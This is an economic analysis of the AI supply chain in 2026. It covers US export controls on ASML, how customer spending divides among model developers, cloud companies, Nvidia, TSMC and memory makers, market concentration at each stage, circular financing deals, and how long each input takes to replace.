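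Members of Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026. It would block sales of DUV machines to China and stop ASML from supplying parts, software and repairs for the hundreds already there. Allies would have 150 days to adopt similar controls, after which the United States could apply the Foreign Direct Product Rule to their companies. The ban on servicing may matter most, since the machines eventually need spare parts.

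The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper that cites Reuters, reports that if the bill passes, the Dutch government plans to ask Washington not to enforce it and may seek European countermeasures. The bill's supporters had attached it to the annual defence bill. By 8 December, it seemed the ASML curbs might be delayed until 2027 because Senator Ruben Gallego wanted to narrow them first, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

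Companies in allied countries would account for most of the lost sales. The bill would put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) reports that JPMorgan expects ASML's 2028 revenue to be about 10 percent lower if the controls take effect. Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon could lose Chinese customers too. American equipment makers would lose few of the sales that existing rules still allow, and they would face less foreign competition in China.

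The security gain is harder to estimate. If the controls slow China's progress in AI, the allies would benefit along with the United States. But The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that members of the Dutch parliament warned Congress that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it aims to protect. As with jet engines, restrictions encourage China to make its own machines, and they take away revenue that ASML could spend on better ones. China has already built a prototype EUV machine, although most industry experts think a fully working one could be ten years away.

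Dutch officials also doubt that Washington applies the same standard to its own companies. The Trump administration has agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to China. TSMC needs ASML's EUV machines to make those chips, so China is allowed to buy chips from Nvidia that it could not make itself without ASML's machines.

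## Who earns the money from AI now

Someone who pays to use an AI model also pays indirectly for Nvidia's chips, TSMC's factories and ASML's machines. In late 2026 Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, was earning far more than the companies that build the models. Following $100 of a customer's spending along the supply chain shows how the money divides.

### The iPod precedent

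Greg Linden, Kenneth Kraemer and Jason Dedrick worked out a method for this in 2007, using an Apple iPod that sold for $299. They took a list of its parts with estimated prices. They then looked up each supplier's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product, and multiplied the two:

value a supplier captures = price of the part × supplier's gross margin

The iPod's most expensive part was a Toshiba hard drive, which cost Apple about $73. Toshiba kept about $19 of that, a margin of roughly 26 percent, and the rest covered its parts and factory labour. Apple kept $80, and American shops and distributors got $75. The researchers assigned each sum to the country where the company had its headquarters, which gave the United States about $163 and Japan about $26. A factory in China assembled the iPod for about $4, but trade statistics counted the full factory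 price of roughly $150 as a Chinese export.

The method leaves out factory wages, so the three researchers later counted jobs too. About two-thirds of the jobs that the iPod supported in 2006 were outside the United States, but American workers earned more than twice as much in total as workers abroad, because many of the Americans were engineers and managers.

### Following $100

An AI service has no list of parts, but company accounts can partly replace one. From July to September 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had revenue of $17.0 billion. It spent about $9.9 billion of that on computing and infrastructure, according to 财经网's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026). So $58 of every $100 that customers paid went on computing. The later steps are estimates:

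1. Cloud companies, which own the data centres, keep perhaps $14 of the $58 as profit and spend $9 on electricity and daily running. Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of about 35 percent of revenue in 2025, but renting out AI chips usually pays less well than its other services.
2. The remaining $35 pays for the data centres, with their cost spread over their working life. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts chips and other equipment at around 80 percent of a data centre's cost, which makes $28. Suppose Nvidia gets $22 of it.
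3. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75 percent, so it keeps $16.50 and pays $5.50 to suppliers. Suppose a little under half of that goes to memory makers and a third to TSMC.
4. TSMC and the memory makers spend a little under a quarter of their revenue on machines from ASML and others.

| Who | Receives | Passes on | Keeps | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | $100.00 | $58.00 | $42.00 | Anthropic's accounts |
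| Cloud company | $58.00 | $44.00 | $14.00 | Estimate |
| Electricity suppliers and data-centre staff | $9.00 | | $9.00 | Estimate |
| Data-centre builders | $7.00 | | $7.00 | Estimate |
| Makers of other equipment | $6.00 | | $6.00 | Estimate |
| Nvidia | $22.00 | $5.50 | $16.50 | Estimated payment, reported margin |
| Memory makers | $2.50 | $0.60 | $1.90 | Estimate |
| TSMC | $1.80 | $0.40 | $1.40 | Estimate |
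| Makers of other chip parts | $1.20 | | $1.20 | Estimate |
| Chip machine makers | $1.00 | | $1.00 | Estimate |

The amount each company keeps is more than its profit, because it also covers wages, taxes and payments to suppliers outside the table. The split depends heavily on the cloud company's margin. If the cloud company kept $8 instead of $14, Nvidia would keep about $19. Anthropic runs many of its models on chips that Google and Amazon designed, so in its case some of the money attributed to Nvidia goes to those two companies.

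TSMC keeps less than $2 of the $100, but most of the other companies in the table would have little to sell without its factories.

### Profit by layer

Anthropic kept $42 of each $100 of revenue after paying for computing, but it still had to cover staff and other costs. By its own adjusted measure, it made an operating profit of $15 per $100. That measure excludes share-based pay and about $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity. With those included, Anthropic lost $3 per $100 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

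OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is much further from a profit. It had revenue of $10.0 billion in the same quarter and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). That is a loss of $109 for every $100 of revenue, down from $150 in the quarter before.

In effect, investors pay for part of what OpenAI's customers use, and much of the investors' money goes on to suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, based on accounts that reached the press without an official filing. OpenAI paid Microsoft close to half of that $34 billion, which was more than it received from all its customers.

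| Company | Layer | Period | Revenue | Profit | Profit per 100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Models | Jul–Sep 2026 | $10.0bn | −$10.9bn (adjusted operating) | −109 |
| Anthropic | Models | Jul–Sep 2026 | $17.0bn | −$0.6bn (operating) | −3 |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud | 2025, full year | $128.7bn | $45.6bn (operating) | 35 |
| Nvidia | Chip design | Aug–Oct 2026 | $115.8bn | $65.3bn (net) | 56 |
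| TSMC | Chip manufacturing | Oct–Dec 2025 | $33.7bn | about $16bn (net) | 48 |
| SK Hynix | Memory | Oct–Dec 2025 | about $23bn | about $13bn (operating) | 58 |
| ASML | Chip machines | Jul–Sep 2026 | €11.7bn | €5.0bn (net) | 43 |

The last column allows only a rough comparison because it mixes operating profit, which is before interest and tax, with net profit, which is after both. The TSMC and SK Hynix figures are also older. The two companies' later results are probably higher, because Nvidia's commitments to buy from suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in its latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

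Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre equipment in that quarter, about four times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, yet it received only $22 in the $100 example. The difference arises mainly because cloud companies pay for chips at once and earn the money back over several years, if customers come. They also use the chips for their own products. More than half of Nvidia's data-centre sales, $60.1 billion, went to hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud data centres. They can afford to buy ahead of demand because their other businesses are large. Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of $127.6 billion in its latest quarter, and Microsoft had $92.3 billion.

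A good part of Nvidia's profit in 2026 came from purchases that other companies made because of their expectations about AI. If those expectations are wrong, Nvidia keeps the profit it has already made, and the cloud companies and their lenders bear the loss.

### Three theses about who will profit

In May 2026 the economist Luis Garicano and his co-author Jesús Saa-Requejo argued that developers are making the wrong bet. Developers assume that whoever has the best model will get most of the money. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, expect the money to go past them in both directions, for three reasons:

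- Customers can switch from one model to another at almost no cost.
- A few suppliers control the scarce inputs, above all advanced chips and memory, and will probably go on doing so.
- Better models are not what most organisations lack. The firms that gain most will be those that reorganise their work around AI.

Developers' results since then support the second thesis strongly and the first only in part. The third is harder to test.

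### Switching and the price of free models

A company that sends text to a model and gets text back can often change supplier by editing a setting, and it has no tie like the friends who keep people on Facebook. Open-weight models make the threat to leave more credible. Any cloud company can sell access to one, so competition keeps the price close to the cost of running it. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model that cost $1.15 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), with Claude Opus 4.6, which cost $25.

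A closed model can still charge more than an open one, up to a limit:

highest price = price of the open model + value of the better result + cost of switching

Suppose a programming job uses a million tokens, and the closed model saves the programmer half an hour of corrections, worth $30. The customer would pay up to about $31 to use the closed model. If the job is to sort emails and both models do it equally well, the limit is $1.15 plus the cost of switching. Open-weight models therefore hold prices down mainly for easier work. For the hardest work, competition comes from other closed models of similar quality.

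The limit matters less the further behind open models are. One commenter on Garicano and Saa-Requejo's essay, who co-wrote a proposal for a European "CERN for AI", objected that Chinese open models were falling further behind. He cited a US government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the best-known Chinese open models. If he is right, the best developers can charge more for difficult work than Garicano and Saa-Requejo suggest.

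Anthropic's third-quarter results are some evidence that customers switch between AI companies. Its revenue grew 47 percent, compared with 144 percent in the quarter before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slowdown partly to users' dislike of several Claude models and to an impressive new model from OpenAI. OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50 percent in the same quarter, after a slower period, as demand for its newer models picked up, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. But since both companies grew by almost half in three months, most of their growth must have come from new spending rather than from each other's customers.

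Prices also fell less than one might expect. Anthropic told investors that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, less than 4 percent of the total. Customers who had been with it for a year were spending roughly nine times as much as before. That doesn't prove they are locked in, since a company can spend more with Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time. But PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argues that large customers find it hard to leave. It estimates that a benchmark lead loses half its value in six to twelve months, while switching stays difficult because big companies build the model into their own systems and come to rely on the developer's support.

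Investors seem to agree with PitchBook. Anthropic's share sale in November valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). That is around 150 times its annualized third-quarter adjusted operating profit, which makes sense only if profits grow enormously. The shares would be a poor investment if customers could leave as easily as the first thesis supposes.

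### Scarce chips

The second thesis has held up better. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, on TSMC's "N3" production lines, which make many of the most advanced chips. AI chips made up 9 percent of these lines' output in 2025, and SemiAnalysis expected that share to reach 60 percent in 2026 and 90 percent in 2027. Nvidia and the hyperscalers have reserved capacity for years ahead, so a newcomer can't simply outbid them. TSMC and Nvidia could charge more than they do, but Garicano and Saa-Requejo think the two companies prefer to let the market grow and earn more from it later.

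The shortage raised Anthropic's costs. In the last quarter of 2025 the company took in about 67 cents for each dollar it spent on computing, and by the second quarter of 2026 this had risen to $2.08, as Tully reports. In the third quarter it fell to about $1.71. Anthropic had to buy some $5 billion of computing at short notice, at significantly higher prices than it would have paid under long contracts. If the extra cost was only 20 percent, it came to more than $800 million, so suppliers reduced Anthropic's margin at least as much as customers did. Longer contracts would avoid this extra cost, but they carry their own risk. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay for the computing whether or not its customers stay.

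Even Nvidia may have to pay more of its revenue to suppliers. It expects its gross margin to fall from about 75 percent to between 71 and 72 percent next quarter. On expected revenue of $130 billion, that would move roughly $4 billion from Nvidia to the companies that make its products. More expensive memory is one likely reason, although new products also tend to cost more to make at first.

Memory chip profits may not stay high, because DRAM makers have gone from shortages to heavy losses before. ASML and TSMC are probably safer, because few if any rivals could match what they make, even with unlimited money.

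### Firms that reorganise

Garicano and Saa-Requejo illustrate the third thesis with a tax authority that wants to catch fraud. A model can already read old files and pick out suspicious returns, but officials must legally justify each decision and defend it on appeal, and a better model does little to speed up that work. The two also note that the United States spent $27 billion starting in 2009 to put hospital records on computers. More than a decade later, doctors spent about half their day filling in those records and a quarter of it with patients.

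Many companies have been slow to change. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* cites a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, in which only 7 percent used AI significantly and 27 percent did not use it at all. The firms most often blamed a lack of skills. This shows that reorganising is hard, but the firms that manage it may not keep the profit, since competition may force them to pass the savings on to their customers.

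AI developers' revenue growth also suggests that better models matter more than the thesis implies. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $4.8 billion to $17.0 billion between the first and third quarters of 2026, even though far cheaper models were available. Most of the growth probably came from coding, where organisations need to reorganise less to use AI, so the tax authority may not have benefited yet.

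### The case for the developers

The best argument that developers will end up with the money is based on learning effects. Google had no social network to keep its users, yet it beat Microsoft in search because more searches gave it more data, which improved its results and attracted more searches. An AI developer with more users might improve its models in the same way.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo take this seriously but see two differences from Google's case. The most useful data is on the customers' own servers, and contracts usually forbid the developer from training on it. Google also had far more searches than Microsoft, whereas the gap between the leading AI developers and the open-weight models is smaller. They accept that learning effects may work in some fields, such as coding, and that a self-improving model would be the extreme case.

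Anthropic is pursuing that extreme case. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as a bet on using AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the bet fails. A developer can learn from its own engineers' use of the model, so contracts with customers would not prevent this. PitchBook reports that Claude already handles more than 80 percent of the production code that Anthropic adds to its products. If this approach gave one developer a lead that others could not close, its customers would have no comparable alternative, and the first thesis would fail.

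### Taxes and shareholders

The developer, the cloud company and Nvidia together keep about $72 of the $100, which counts as American profit under the iPod study's method. But a company's headquarters is only a rough guide to who ends up with its profit.

The US government takes a share through corporate tax, at 21 percent on most profits and about 14 percent on some income from foreign customers. From May to July 2026, Nvidia had adjusted operating income of $64.0 billion and adjusted net income of $54.0 billion. The difference is mostly tax, which goes mainly to the United States, where Nvidia reports most of its income. OpenAI and Anthropic pay little corporate tax while they are making losses, but their well-paid employees owe income tax. Cloud companies can postpone much of their tax because a 2025 law lets them deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. Taiwan and South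 Korea also collect corporate tax, from TSMC and SK Hynix respectively. A customer's own government may get little more than sales tax.

After tax, the profit belongs to shareholders. Nvidia spent $28.1 billion on dividends and share buybacks in its latest quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Foreigners own roughly 18 percent of all shares in US companies. If Nvidia is typical, about $12 billion of its $65.3 billion quarterly profit belongs to them. Norway doesn't make chips or leading models, but its state investment fund held about 1.3 percent of Nvidia at the end of 2025, which would entitle it to around $850 million of that quarter's profit.

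Foreign investors, many of them American funds, hold about 70 percent of TSMC, while the Taiwanese government holds about 6 percent. Taiwan gets the factories, wages and tax, but most of the dividends go abroad.

Foreign funds also own parts of the developers. Singapore's GIC and Abu Dhabi's MGX have invested in Anthropic, and Japan's SoftBank held about 11 percent of OpenAI at the end of 2025. Such a stake does not necessarily bring control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares, held mainly by business partners, that has a full claim on profits but no votes. The founders have a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most shareholder matters and no claim on profits.

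The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares. The Council on Foreign Relations credits technology shares with much of the rise in American household wealth since ChatGPT came out, but most Americans received little of that gain.

### What the US government takes directly

The US government has also started to take money from chip companies in unusual ways. In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, in return for export licences. In December President Trump set the government's share at 25 percent for Nvidia's more powerful H200 chip. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government chose to collect the 25 percent as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

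These arrangements have probably raised little so far, since Nvidia's forecasts include no sales of data-centre chips to China. Even sales of $10 billion a year would raise only $2.5 billion a year, compared with Nvidia's ordinary tax bill of about $10 billion a quarter.

In August 2025 the US government took about 10 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by turning grants it had already promised into shares at $20.47 each. By January 2026 the shares were worth about twice as much. The government had paid for lithography research in the 1990s without getting any shares, but its Intel stake lets it profit when its subsidies succeed. That financial interest may also make it a less neutral regulator of Intel's competitors.

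### What users gain, country by country

By the autumn of 2026, Nvidia's net profit was running at about $260 billion a year, more than the $183 billion a year that surveys suggest American users gain from chatbots. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Nvidia sells worldwide and the surveys covered only American consumers. Still, AI's suppliers so far seem to keep far more of the value they create than the 2 percent that Nordhaus found innovators keep.

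The gains to businesses could change that comparison, but economists disagree about their size. The Council on Foreign Relations cites Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise US productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. In an economy of about $30 trillion, that is worth around $200 billion a year by the end of the decade, less than Nvidia earns now. Anthropic estimated in late 2025 that AI could add 1.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade, or roughly $6 trillion a year. Acemoglu relied on evidence from much weaker models, and Anthropic has an interest in a high number, so the true figure may well be between the two.

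For other countries, the best available guide is how many people do work that AI can help with. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, calculated this for 141 countries. They started with estimates of each occupation's exposure, meaning the share of working time that AI could save, and then took the average across a country's workers:

national exposure = sum of (share of workers in an occupation × exposure of that occupation)

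A country's average exposure would be 0.3 if half of its workers were clerks with an exposure of 0.5 and half were farmers with 0.1. The actual averages range from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg, which has many bankers and accountants. Office and other knowledge work makes up 61 percent of employment in the United States, 14 percent in India and 5 percent in Mozambique. Women are more exposed than men in 91 percent of countries, mainly because more of them work in offices and sales.

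Exposure also predicts use. A country whose exposure is 0.1 higher than another's uses Claude about twelve times as much per working-age person. Some of this must reflect wealth, since richer countries have more office workers and more people who can afford AI. Exposure is a poor measure of gain, because an hour that AI saves can mean a cheaper service, a higher wage or a lost job.

The United States ranked 24th by the share of people who used generative AI in the second half of 2025, according to a Microsoft report cited by the Council on Foreign Relations. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore ranked near the top. Both have invested heavily in fast internet and training, and neither needed a leading AI developer of its own to achieve widespread use.

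AI can also affect people through a relative's job abroad. Money sent home by workers abroad makes up about 25 percent of national income in Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, and more than 80 percent of that money comes from the United States. Murugan and colleagues therefore rate these countries as much more exposed to AI than they would be based on domestic jobs alone. If AI reduced the wages of Hondurans working in Texas, their families at home would lose income even if nobody in Honduras used AI.

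## How chip, cloud and model firms depend on one another

In 2025 the world produced about 909 tonnes of raw gallium, a metal used in lasers, radio chips and power supplies. Even at $1,000 a kilogram, a year's output would be worth about $900 million, less than Nvidia takes in every day. But China produces 99 percent of it and has already cut off American buyers once. The suppliers that could stop others are therefore not necessarily the ones that earn the most.

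### How concentrated each stage is

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). They square each supplier's market share in percent and add up the results:

HHI = (first share)² + (second share)² + (third share)² + ...

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of suppliers' percentage shares. It is 10,000 for a single supplier and 100 for a hundred suppliers with 1 percent each. US competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Only three firms make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. If SK Hynix has 57 percent of the market, Samsung 22 and Micron 21, the index is 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174. That is as concentrated as a market with 2.4 equal-sized suppliers (10,000 ÷ 4,174).

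Akimitsu compiled the index for most stages of AI production in July 2026, largely from 2025 data.

| Stage | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
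| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |

Nvidia is missing from the table because Akimitsu gives only its share of the market for AI processors, about 86 percent. That share alone would put the index at about 7,400.

Competition authorities have mostly looked at models and cloud computing, the two least concentrated stages. Akimitsu argues that they could do little about the other stages anyway, since merger review cannot create a competitor to ASML or apply to a refinery in China. Governments have to use export controls and subsidies instead.

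Akimitsu accepts that the index measures how few suppliers there are, but not how hard it would be to find or build another one. This matters because a firm with 90 percent of a market has little power if its customers could replace it within a month.

### Counting by firm and by nation

The gallium figure counts China as one supplier, although several Chinese companies produce the metal. This makes sense because the Chinese government decides who gets an export licence. But the same reasoning applies to other stages. SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, so counting memory by nation raises its index from 4,174 to roughly 6,700.

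The difference is largest for models. Akimitsu puts the 2025 index at about 490 when counting the frontier models that each developer released, which is equivalent to about 20 firms releasing the same number of models each. Chinese organisations released 79 of that year's 164 frontier models and American ones released 68, which gives a national index of about 4,040, equivalent to two and a half equal countries. Akimitsu's own figure by country is higher, at 5,539, but it isn't quite comparable with the 2025 developer index because it rests on only 23 models from the first seven months of 2026.

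Counting models gives a minor release the same weight as the best one. By this count China was ahead of the United States in 2025, although American companies had the strongest models.

Usage data partly reflects quality, since people tend to choose models that work. Akimitsu uses figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. In July 2026 Chinese developers had about 66 percent of the activity there and American developers 33 percent, which makes the national index about 5,400, compared with 1,150 by firm. But OpenRouter attracts customers who compare prices, and its figures exclude customers who go directly to OpenAI or Anthropic. Those two companies had combined revenue of $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the United States would have a much larger share in an index based on revenue.

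By all these measures, model development is spread across many developers in two countries. A customer who loses access to one American model can turn to several others. If the US government told every American developer to refuse that customer, most of the remaining choices would be Chinese.

### Higher prices and lost supply

A supplier with no competitors could simply charge more. Akimitsu explains why this matters little for most minerals:

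rise in the product's cost = input's share of the cost × rise in the input's price

Suppose a $30,000 processor contains $3 worth of some mineral. If the mineral's price rises tenfold, the processor costs $27 more to make, which is less than 0.1 percent of its price. If the mineral is unavailable, the manufacturer can't make the processor. A government that wants to do harm will therefore refuse to sell the mineral rather than raise its price.

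AI processors are made mainly of silicon, so a gallium shortage would first affect the power supplies and optical links around them. Data centres need this equipment too, but its makers can sometimes use other materials.

The argument also doesn't apply to the processors. In the earlier example, Nvidia received $22 of every $100 that customers spent on AI. If it raised its prices by half, the same computing would cost $11 more, so Nvidia can do harm by raising prices as well as by limiting supply.

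Electricity is the largest cost of running a model if hardware is excluded, but a much smaller share of the total if hardware is included. The United States has many electricity producers, but a new power plant typically waits about five years for a connection to the grid, so a developer may have plenty of chips without the power to run them.

### Contracts and shareholdings

Contracts also bind the developers and their suppliers to each other. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed computing contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic, though some of the amounts included are upper limits. The next largest buyer, Microsoft, has $70.9 billion.

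Anthropic must pay its largest suppliers a minimum amount even if it doesn't use their computing. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the minimum at $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. The contracts run until 2033 or, in Amazon's case, 2036. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic can leave early only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. OpenAI has published much less about its own terms.

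| Supplier | Ties with OpenAI | Ties with Anthropic | Own AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% of the shares in October 2025; $250bn contract | Agreed to invest up to $5bn; contract for at least $44.9bn | Maia |
| Amazon | Agreed to invest up to $50bn; contracts for about $138bn | Notes and shares that Amazon values at $238.7bn; contract for at least $110.0bn | Trainium |
| Google | No known stake; cloud contract of unknown size | Bought $10.0bn of shares in 2026, besides earlier investments; contract for at least $121.3bn | TPU |
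| Oracle | No known stake; contract for about $300bn | No known stake or large contract | None |
| Nvidia | Agreed to invest $30bn; sells chips, mostly through cloud companies | Agreed to invest up to $10bn; sells chips, mostly through cloud companies | Sells them to others |

Several of these companies also compete with one another. Google rents computing power to Anthropic and sells Gemini models that compete with Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic also rents Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI, the SpaceX subsidiary that develops the Grok models, for up to $120.5 billion.

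The investments give suppliers little formal control over Anthropic. Their shares mostly carry no votes, and the agreements limit Amazon to 12 percent of the company and Google to 14.99 percent, although each can waive its own limit. The contracts give suppliers more influence. Google, for example, has offered Anthropic up to $20 billion in further financing but can delay some of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets.

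Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's chips, which makes it less dependent on any one supplier, according to the investment site inter.capital. Google and Amazon need Nvidia less because they have their own chips. But TSMC manufactures all three kinds, so using several would not help if TSMC's factories stopped. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced chip manufacturing at 92 percent.

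### How circular financing works

Financing is circular when a supplier gives a customer money that the customer then spends on the supplier's products. Amazon's 2026 deal with Anthropic is an example:

1. Amazon paid about $5 billion for new Anthropic shares under an agreement signed in April.
2. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, an average of about $11 billion a year.
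3. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity.

If Anthropic spends the first $5 billion on Amazon's computing, which would take five and a half months at the average rate, Amazon gets its cash back, less the cost of running the data centres, and reports $5 billion of cloud revenue. Anthropic gets the computing and Amazon keeps the shares, so Amazon has in effect paid for the shares with computing.

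There is nothing improper about this, and both sides may benefit. But the $5 billion looks like customer demand even though the supplier provided the money. Even if Amazon provides the full $20 billion, however, that covers only 18 percent of what Anthropic has promised to spend, so the other $90 billion has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

Money can also circulate among three companies. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a November 2025 deal in which Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed $30 billion to Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft buys many of its AI chips from Nvidia, so some of Nvidia's investment will probably return to it as sales.

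Broadcom, which helps design Google's TPU chips, leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary and will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of the lease payments. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that no cash changes hands when Anthropic draws on the notes. Interest, normally 9 percent a year, is added to the debt every quarter, so a $1 billion note left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion.

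The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned in November that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which made trouble in one place more likely to spread. According to Bank figures reported in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), hyperscalers were on course to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, and their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceeded $4 trillion. Some of the borrowing goes through separate companies that the hyperscalers support with leases and guarantees, so outsiders cannot easily tell who would have to pay in a default.

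Financial trouble at Anthropic might spread to its suppliers and to lenders. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic counts about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. Kahn reports that in June its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic has promised its suppliers roughly $83 for each $1 that its customers have promised it, although it can cancel some of its own commitments. If customers left and Anthropic couldn't pay, Amazon would lose a large buyer just as its Anthropic shares fell in value. Lenders who had financed data centres in reliance on Anthropic's contracts would lose money too.

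The Bank did not predict such a failure, and it judged that the British financial system had been resilient so far. But British banks and pension funds could bear some of the losses, even though the developers, the cloud companies and most of their profits are American.

### Who would be hurt more

OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue between July and September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total, according to Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. OpenAI's own revenue in those three months was also $10 billion. Microsoft could survive losing OpenAI's business much more easily than OpenAI could survive losing Microsoft's computing, but losing OpenAI would still badly hurt Microsoft's AI business. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, cites an analysis of Microsoft's filings that attributes around 70 percent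 of its AI revenue to OpenAI. Both companies have since found other partners. OpenAI rents computing from Oracle and Amazon, and Microsoft has invested in Anthropic.

Oracle is in a weaker position. Its $300 billion, five-year contract with OpenAI is worth about $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's revenue in the year to May 2025. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would have to find other tenants for data centres it had borrowed to build.

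*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) similarly compares Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers with their revenue. Each commitment's yearly value is 1.5 percent of revenue for Amazon, about 4 percent for Alphabet, 39 percent for Broadcom and 63 percent for SpaceX. For Nscale, a young data-centre company, it is about 23 times revenue. Unlike Amazon, Nscale probably could not afford to lose this business.

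Amazon's investment still gives Anthropic some protection. If Amazon cut off Anthropic's computing and Anthropic's value fell by a tenth, Amazon's stake would lose about $24 billion on paper, more than Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon for two average years.

SpaceXAI has less reason to be careful. Anthropic expects to pay it about $3.1 billion a month once all the computing is available. From early 2027, either company can give 90 days' notice to end the agreements. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. The cost is probably higher now because the agreements have grown a great deal since they were announced.

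Whether SpaceXAI or Anthropic has more bargaining power depends on the market. Computing is scarce at the moment, so SpaceXAI could rent the chips to another customer or use them for Grok, while Anthropic would have to pay a high price for whatever it could find at short notice. In a glut, Anthropic could switch to a cheaper supplier, and SpaceX would have to replace more than half of its revenue.

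### How long each input takes to replace

The damage from losing a supplier also depends on how long existing stocks and equipment last:

time without supply = time to find a replacement − time that existing stocks last

If a factory loses its supply of a mineral that takes three years to replace, six months' stock would still leave it without the mineral for two and a half years. A bank that loses access to a closed model has no stock to draw on, but it may need only two weeks to switch to another model.

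| Input | Rough time to replace | What causes the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Closed AI model | Days to months | Adapting and testing the customer's own systems |
| Large amounts of rented computing | Months to years | Little spare capacity |
| Nvidia's processors | One to several years | Rewriting software and getting production capacity at TSMC |
| New US power plants | About five years | Waiting for a grid connection |
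| TSMC's most advanced factories | Five years or more | Building factories and training staff |
| ASML's EUV machines | Ten years or more | Making thousands of difficult parts work together |
| Raw gallium | A few years | Adding equipment to existing alumina plants |
| Refined rare earths | Five to ten years | Building mines and refineries |

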